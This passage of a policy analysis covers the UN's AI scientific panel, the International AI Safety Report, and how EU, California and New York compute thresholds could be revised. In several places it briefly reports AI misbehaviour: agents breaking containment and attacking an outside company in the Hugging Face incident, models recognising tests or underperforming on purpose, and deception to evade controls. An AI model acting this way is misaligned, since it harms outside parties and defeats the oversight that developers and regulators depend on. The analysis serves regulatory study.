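The argument over money is similar. The July report named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. They want the money to go into a common pool so that nobody can link a donor to a particular piece of work. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times on 25 September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged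 conflicts of interest.

A tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding. Four days before the article appeared, the panel had published a brief on a serious failure at OpenAI, which a captured panel would have had reason to avoid. But the brief also heavily emphasized how the whole industry trains its agents, so it does not prove that the panel is independent. The panel would lose less trust if it had disclosed such ties itself before a journalist did.

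Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, accepts that each of Bengio's roles may be properly governed but asks who checks how they fit together. Kahl notes that Bengio chairs the Safety Report, sits on the advisory board of a British research funding programme and leads a project that the programme funds. Britain also announced in 2025 that it would give Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because Bengio chaired the report. Bengio also has a role on the UN panel, so a serious conflict of interest, if anyone found one, would damage both international AI assessments.

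Eryk Salvaggio criticizes the content of the July report, in which the panel defines AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with earlier definitions. The OECD's 2019 version said that people define a system's objectives, and the EU's AI Act still says that a system "is designed" to operate with some autonomy. The panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that countries without their own AI researchers will copy this wording into policy and find it harder to hold companies responsible.

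Bengio had told reporters two weeks earlier that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives", and the report itself says that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. The panel clearly recognizes that people shape AI, but a lawmaker may borrow a definition without reading the rest of the report. Outside reviewers tend to catch this kind of fault. The July report does not seem to have had outside review, so the panel's speed probably did weaken the report here.

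### Would an "IPCC for AI" settle questions too early?

After the 2023 Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, argued that AI should not have its own IPCC. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats criticisms that the IPCC stresses risks and plays down uncertainty, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill the author teams with people who share their views. These problems could be worse in a young field, because an official consensus might discourage research that would have disproved it. CEI also feared that such a panel might end up approving AI models before their release.

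Neither AI assessment can approve or forbid anything, so that last fear has not come true. The charge of exaggeration is also doubtful. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic in order to reach political agreement, and Ressa's account of the UN panel suggests that consensus made its report milder.

Pressure to conform is a more serious worry. Both AI assessments have a way to report disagreement, which is the usual reply to this worry, but nobody used the UN panel's. Its forty experts, in fields from philosophy to medicine, may have agreed on everything important within a few weeks, or some may have kept quiet because time was short. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the report smoothed over real differences. They want the panel to set out competing views, say what would count as consensus, and use standard terms for uncertainty.

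Their proposal could also make the panel faster, because experts who can publish two views, with the reasons for each, don't have to negotiate a single wording that satisfies everybody. A minister might find such a report less convenient, but it would be less likely to mislead and easier to correct in the next edition.

### Have governments used the reports?

Governments have often said they intend to use the UN panel's work. Morocco's delegate told the June meeting that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Uganda's delegate said that countries like Uganda lack the basic scientific facilities to evaluate advanced systems. Estonia and El Salvador, which chaired the Global Dialogue in Geneva, planned to use the panel's findings in the discussions there, though delegates had only five days to read them beforehand.

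No government appears to have cited either AI report as its reason for a law, a ban or an international commitment. This is weak evidence that the reports had no influence, because officials rarely say where an idea came from and the UN report is only five months old. The Safety Report has been out for almost two years, and its clearest documented user is the UN panel.

A report can influence governments that had no part in writing it. Britain alone commissioned the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, but Pouget and colleagues note that the UN took it up widely. Government approval therefore isn't essential, but an AI report without it has to persuade people by its quality.

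Some decisions also happen too quickly for either assessment to inform them. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days and ended the night before the UN panel published its first report. Even a brief produced as quickly as the one in September would have come six weeks after the models were switched back on. To inform a decision like that, a panel would need an up-to-date assessment of the models before the dispute began.

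The governments that trust the panel also want different things from it. China and Kenya hoped for recommendations, while India and Switzerland wanted the panel to avoid them. The EU welcomed the panel in February but objected in November to the draft resolution on the UN's role in AI. Russia had introduced that resolution, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). A government can apparently accept the panel's account of the evidence and still refuse to let the UN decide how to respond.

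## Could findings about AI change the rules without new legislation?

The ozone panels' findings can lead to stricter limits without a new treaty because the existing one lets governments adjust its limits. Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report is tied to a treaty like this, so a finding by either that models had become far more dangerous would not change any binding limit. The nearest counterparts are regional and state laws. EU officials can change the main threshold in the AI Act without a new law, though they do not appear to have done so yet. In California and New York, officials can only recommend that the legislature make a change.

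### How the EU's threshold works

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which is, roughly, a danger of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

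Training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, is only the first test for classifying it. A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model's capabilities do not justify the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

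The Commission can change the number itself by delegated act, which lets the EU's executive amend non-essential parts of a law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so the rules could rely less on compute and more on tested capability without new legislation. Under the Act's original text, the European Parliament and the EU's governments have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. A revision could therefore take effect in well under a year, whereas an ozone adjustment normally needs at least 12 months. But Article 51 sets no date for a review and requires the Commission to act only "when necessary".

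### What the EU had done by late 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and no revision seems to have followed. That text includes the changes made to the Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law, and shows no change to Article 51. The main amendments, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers.

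The Commission knew that the compute threshold was becoming outdated. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi added that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

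The Act also lets independent scientists ask for action. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026, almost a year after inviting applications. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members vote.

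The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or request safety measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which triggers the extra duties. An alert can therefore extend existing rules to one more model, but it cannot tighten the rules for everyone as an ozone adjustment does. A third of the panel's members can also propose that the Commission demand information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse.

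No alert appears to have become public by the end of November. The panel has mainly worked on the year's loss-of-control incidents. It held a special meeting about them on 9 October, then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed.

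The special meeting took place more than eleven weeks after news of the Hugging Face incident broke. By then the UN panel, which has no legal powers, had published its brief. The EU panel has a fair excuse, because it was seven weeks old when the news broke and the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Staffing may be a more lasting problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

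Findings from the international assessments could still gain legal weight through this panel. Yoshua Bengio, who leads or co-leads both assessments, is also one of the 60 experts on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert must give reasons and relevant facts, which could come from a UN brief as well as from the panel's own work. Using a brief would be quick because the experts would not have to assess the evidence from scratch, but it would also make the three bodies less independent of one another.

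### Yearly reviews in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it must consider factors including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department then sends its recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change the definitions.

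An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced this power with the yearly report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. As a result, no official can change California's threshold, although the law sets a fixed date for reviewing it. The EU lets an official change its threshold but sets no review date. The ozone treaty provides both the power to make changes and a fixed date for review.

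New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a new office in the state's financial regulator to report every year from January 2028 and include any recommended updates to the law. The office can write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements, so it has more freedom than California's department. But the 10^26 figure is part of the statute, so presumably only the legislature could change it.

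Both laws also leave some thresholds to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the developer must review this framework at least yearly and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. These thresholds can change faster than any others described here. A company could tighten its limits the week after an assessment appeared, and the Attorney General could then fine it for breaking them. The company could also loosen its limits, so an assessment body could usefully check whether the published justifications match the evidence.

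### How far a compute threshold drifts

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^25 operations because a model trained with that much compute has some dangerous ability, such as finding serious software flaws without help. Suppose also that better training methods cut the compute needed for this ability threefold every year. After t years, a developer needs

C(t) = 10^25 / 3^t

operations. That is 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A company could then build a model with the dangerous ability using a ninth of the compute in the law, and nobody would presume the model to be risky.

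The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after 1 year | Compute needed after 2 years | Threshold too high after 2 years by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 |
| 5 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 25 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 100 |

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, so at the threefold rate it is already too high by a factor of about 27. New York legislators added theirs through an amendment introduced in January 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new office need not recommend anything until January 2028, so New York's threshold could be too high by a factor of nine before the first official review.

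A yearly revision would stop the error from accumulating. If each revision took effect six months after the evidence behind it, the threshold would be too high by a factor of 3^0.5, or 1.7, at first and by 3^1.5, or 5.2, just before the next revision. Without any revision, the factor would reach 243 after five years. Halving the delay would lower the worst case to about 4, so working faster would help a regulator, but much less than revising the threshold at all.

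Revising the compute threshold would not help with abilities that a model gains after training. New York's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses when it works on a task. A company could therefore make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more time, without moving it closer to the threshold. A single threshold also cannot suit both hacking and biology if the compute needed for one falls faster than the compute needed for the other.

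Lowering the threshold also brings in more developers. A training run that cost tens of millions of euros would cost a few million with a ninth of the compute, even if computing prices had not fallen. Many of the models newly above the threshold would probably be harmless. Some might also have public weights, which the developer can no longer recall.

Whether the threshold should fall at all depends on its aim. It has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but rise as companies spend more on training if the aim is to single out the few most advanced models. The Commission's 2024 explanation gives the second aim, and Bertuzzi's point about tens of models passing the threshold is a reason to raise it. But a higher threshold would exempt even more models that can do what worried legislators in 2023. Scientists can estimate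 how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute is likely to be, but they cannot settle which aim the law should have.

### Compute, tested capability or incidents?

Legislators could instead base a threshold on what a model does in tests, or on what has already gone wrong. The table compares the three types of threshold, partly by California's criteria.

| | Training compute | Tested capability | Incidents |
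|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer knows the rule applies | Before training | After training and testing | After something goes wrong |
| Ease of measurement | Simple arithmetic from the company's records | Weeks of testing, with uncertain results | Easy for visible harm, hard for near misses |
| Who can check | Mostly the company, with rough outside estimates | Anyone with enough access to the model | Victims and investigators, if somebody notices |
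| Easiest way to game it | Train just below the line | Choose weak tests, or train the model to underperform | Fail to look, or classify the event as minor |
| What a revision involves | A new number | New tests and a new pass mark | A new definition |

Compute is the most practical measure but the least relevant, because computation does not itself harm anyone. Tested capability is closest to what governments care about. But models can reach near-maximum scores on a test or recognise that they are being tested, so a legal pass mark might need replacing within a year. Each replacement would also give companies a chance to argue for an easier test.

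Incidents provide the strongest evidence, because no one has to predict whether a model could do what it has already done. However, the legal definition of an incident can exclude important cases. New York's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers stolen model weights or loss of control only if they lead to death or injury. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

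If the Hugging Face incident had happened in 2027 under this law, OpenAI could have argued that the incident did not qualify because nobody is known to have been hurt and the agents broke out during a test. An official could reply that the test was not designed to provoke deception and that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company show a higher risk. The outcome would probably depend on evidence that OpenAI held. New York also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim would not have to wait for the developer to agree that the incident met the definition.

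The three types work better in combination. Developers can tell early from a model's compute that they should expect scrutiny, tests can then show whether the model deserves it, and an incident can prompt officials to reconsider both the compute threshold and the tests. The EU comes closest to this, because a company can contest the compute presumption with evidence about capabilities, and the scientific panel can warn about a model below the threshold. But the Commission has been slow to work out the details. The internal note that made the compute threshold a priority listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside.

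### Objections to adjustable rules

Companies need to know which rules will apply before they spend heavily on a training run. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues more broadly in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the AI Act builds uncertainty about AI models into the law rather than resolving it, because "systemic risk" is such a flexible category. Frequent changes to numerical thresholds could add to that uncertainty. Regulators can limit this by changing thresholds only on dates known in advance and by exempting, at least temporarily, training runs that have already started.

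However, a fixed threshold gives companies less certainty than it seems to. Once dozens of models exceed an outdated threshold, each company has to guess whether the Commission will accept its argument for an exemption. A predictable yearly revision might be easier to plan for.

None of the laws described here gives unelected experts too much power, which is another worry about adjustable rules. In the EU, the Commission decides how to respond to an alert, and Parliament or the national governments can block a new threshold. In the two American states, the experts are officials and the legislature decides. The EU's panel also has stricter rules on independence than the UN panel has published. Its members cannot have conflicts of interest with companies that provide AI models, and their declarations of interest are public. But excluding industry deprives the panel of the inside knowledge that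 makes the ozone treaty's technology panel so useful.

Governments let the UN's AI panel write its report without their approval partly because the report isn't binding. If its findings could automatically change the law, for example by lowering a legal threshold, governments would have a strong reason to demand a say over the wording, and drafting would become as slow as it is at the IPCC. Requiring a separate decision to change the law keeps the assessment fast, but it also lets officials ignore what the experts found.

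Verification is a harder problem. In November, a group of organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, companies may get around a lower threshold by declaring figures below it. Fines will not necessarily deter them. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. The Commission can at least test models itself now, and each check should make false declarations riskier for other companies.

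Rivalry between governments may be the biggest obstacle. A government that tightens its threshold alone risks driving developers or their newest models elsewhere, and the US government has been promoting a single federal law in place of separate state rules. The EU has failed to persuade Donald Trump to support global rules. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it hopes that Democratic gains in the American midterm elections will help, and it is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has warned that this will take time.

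Even without a treaty, governments have some leverage over developers that want access to a large market. New York's law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so it still covers a developer that moves its offices elsewhere but serves customers there. This leverage is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally in another country, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

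Revisions can also spread from one law to another. New York copied California's thresholds, and California's department must consider similar thresholds in international standards. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, to the extent that the purposes of the state's law allow. A well-argued revision to one law could therefore influence several others, but so could a weak federal definition.
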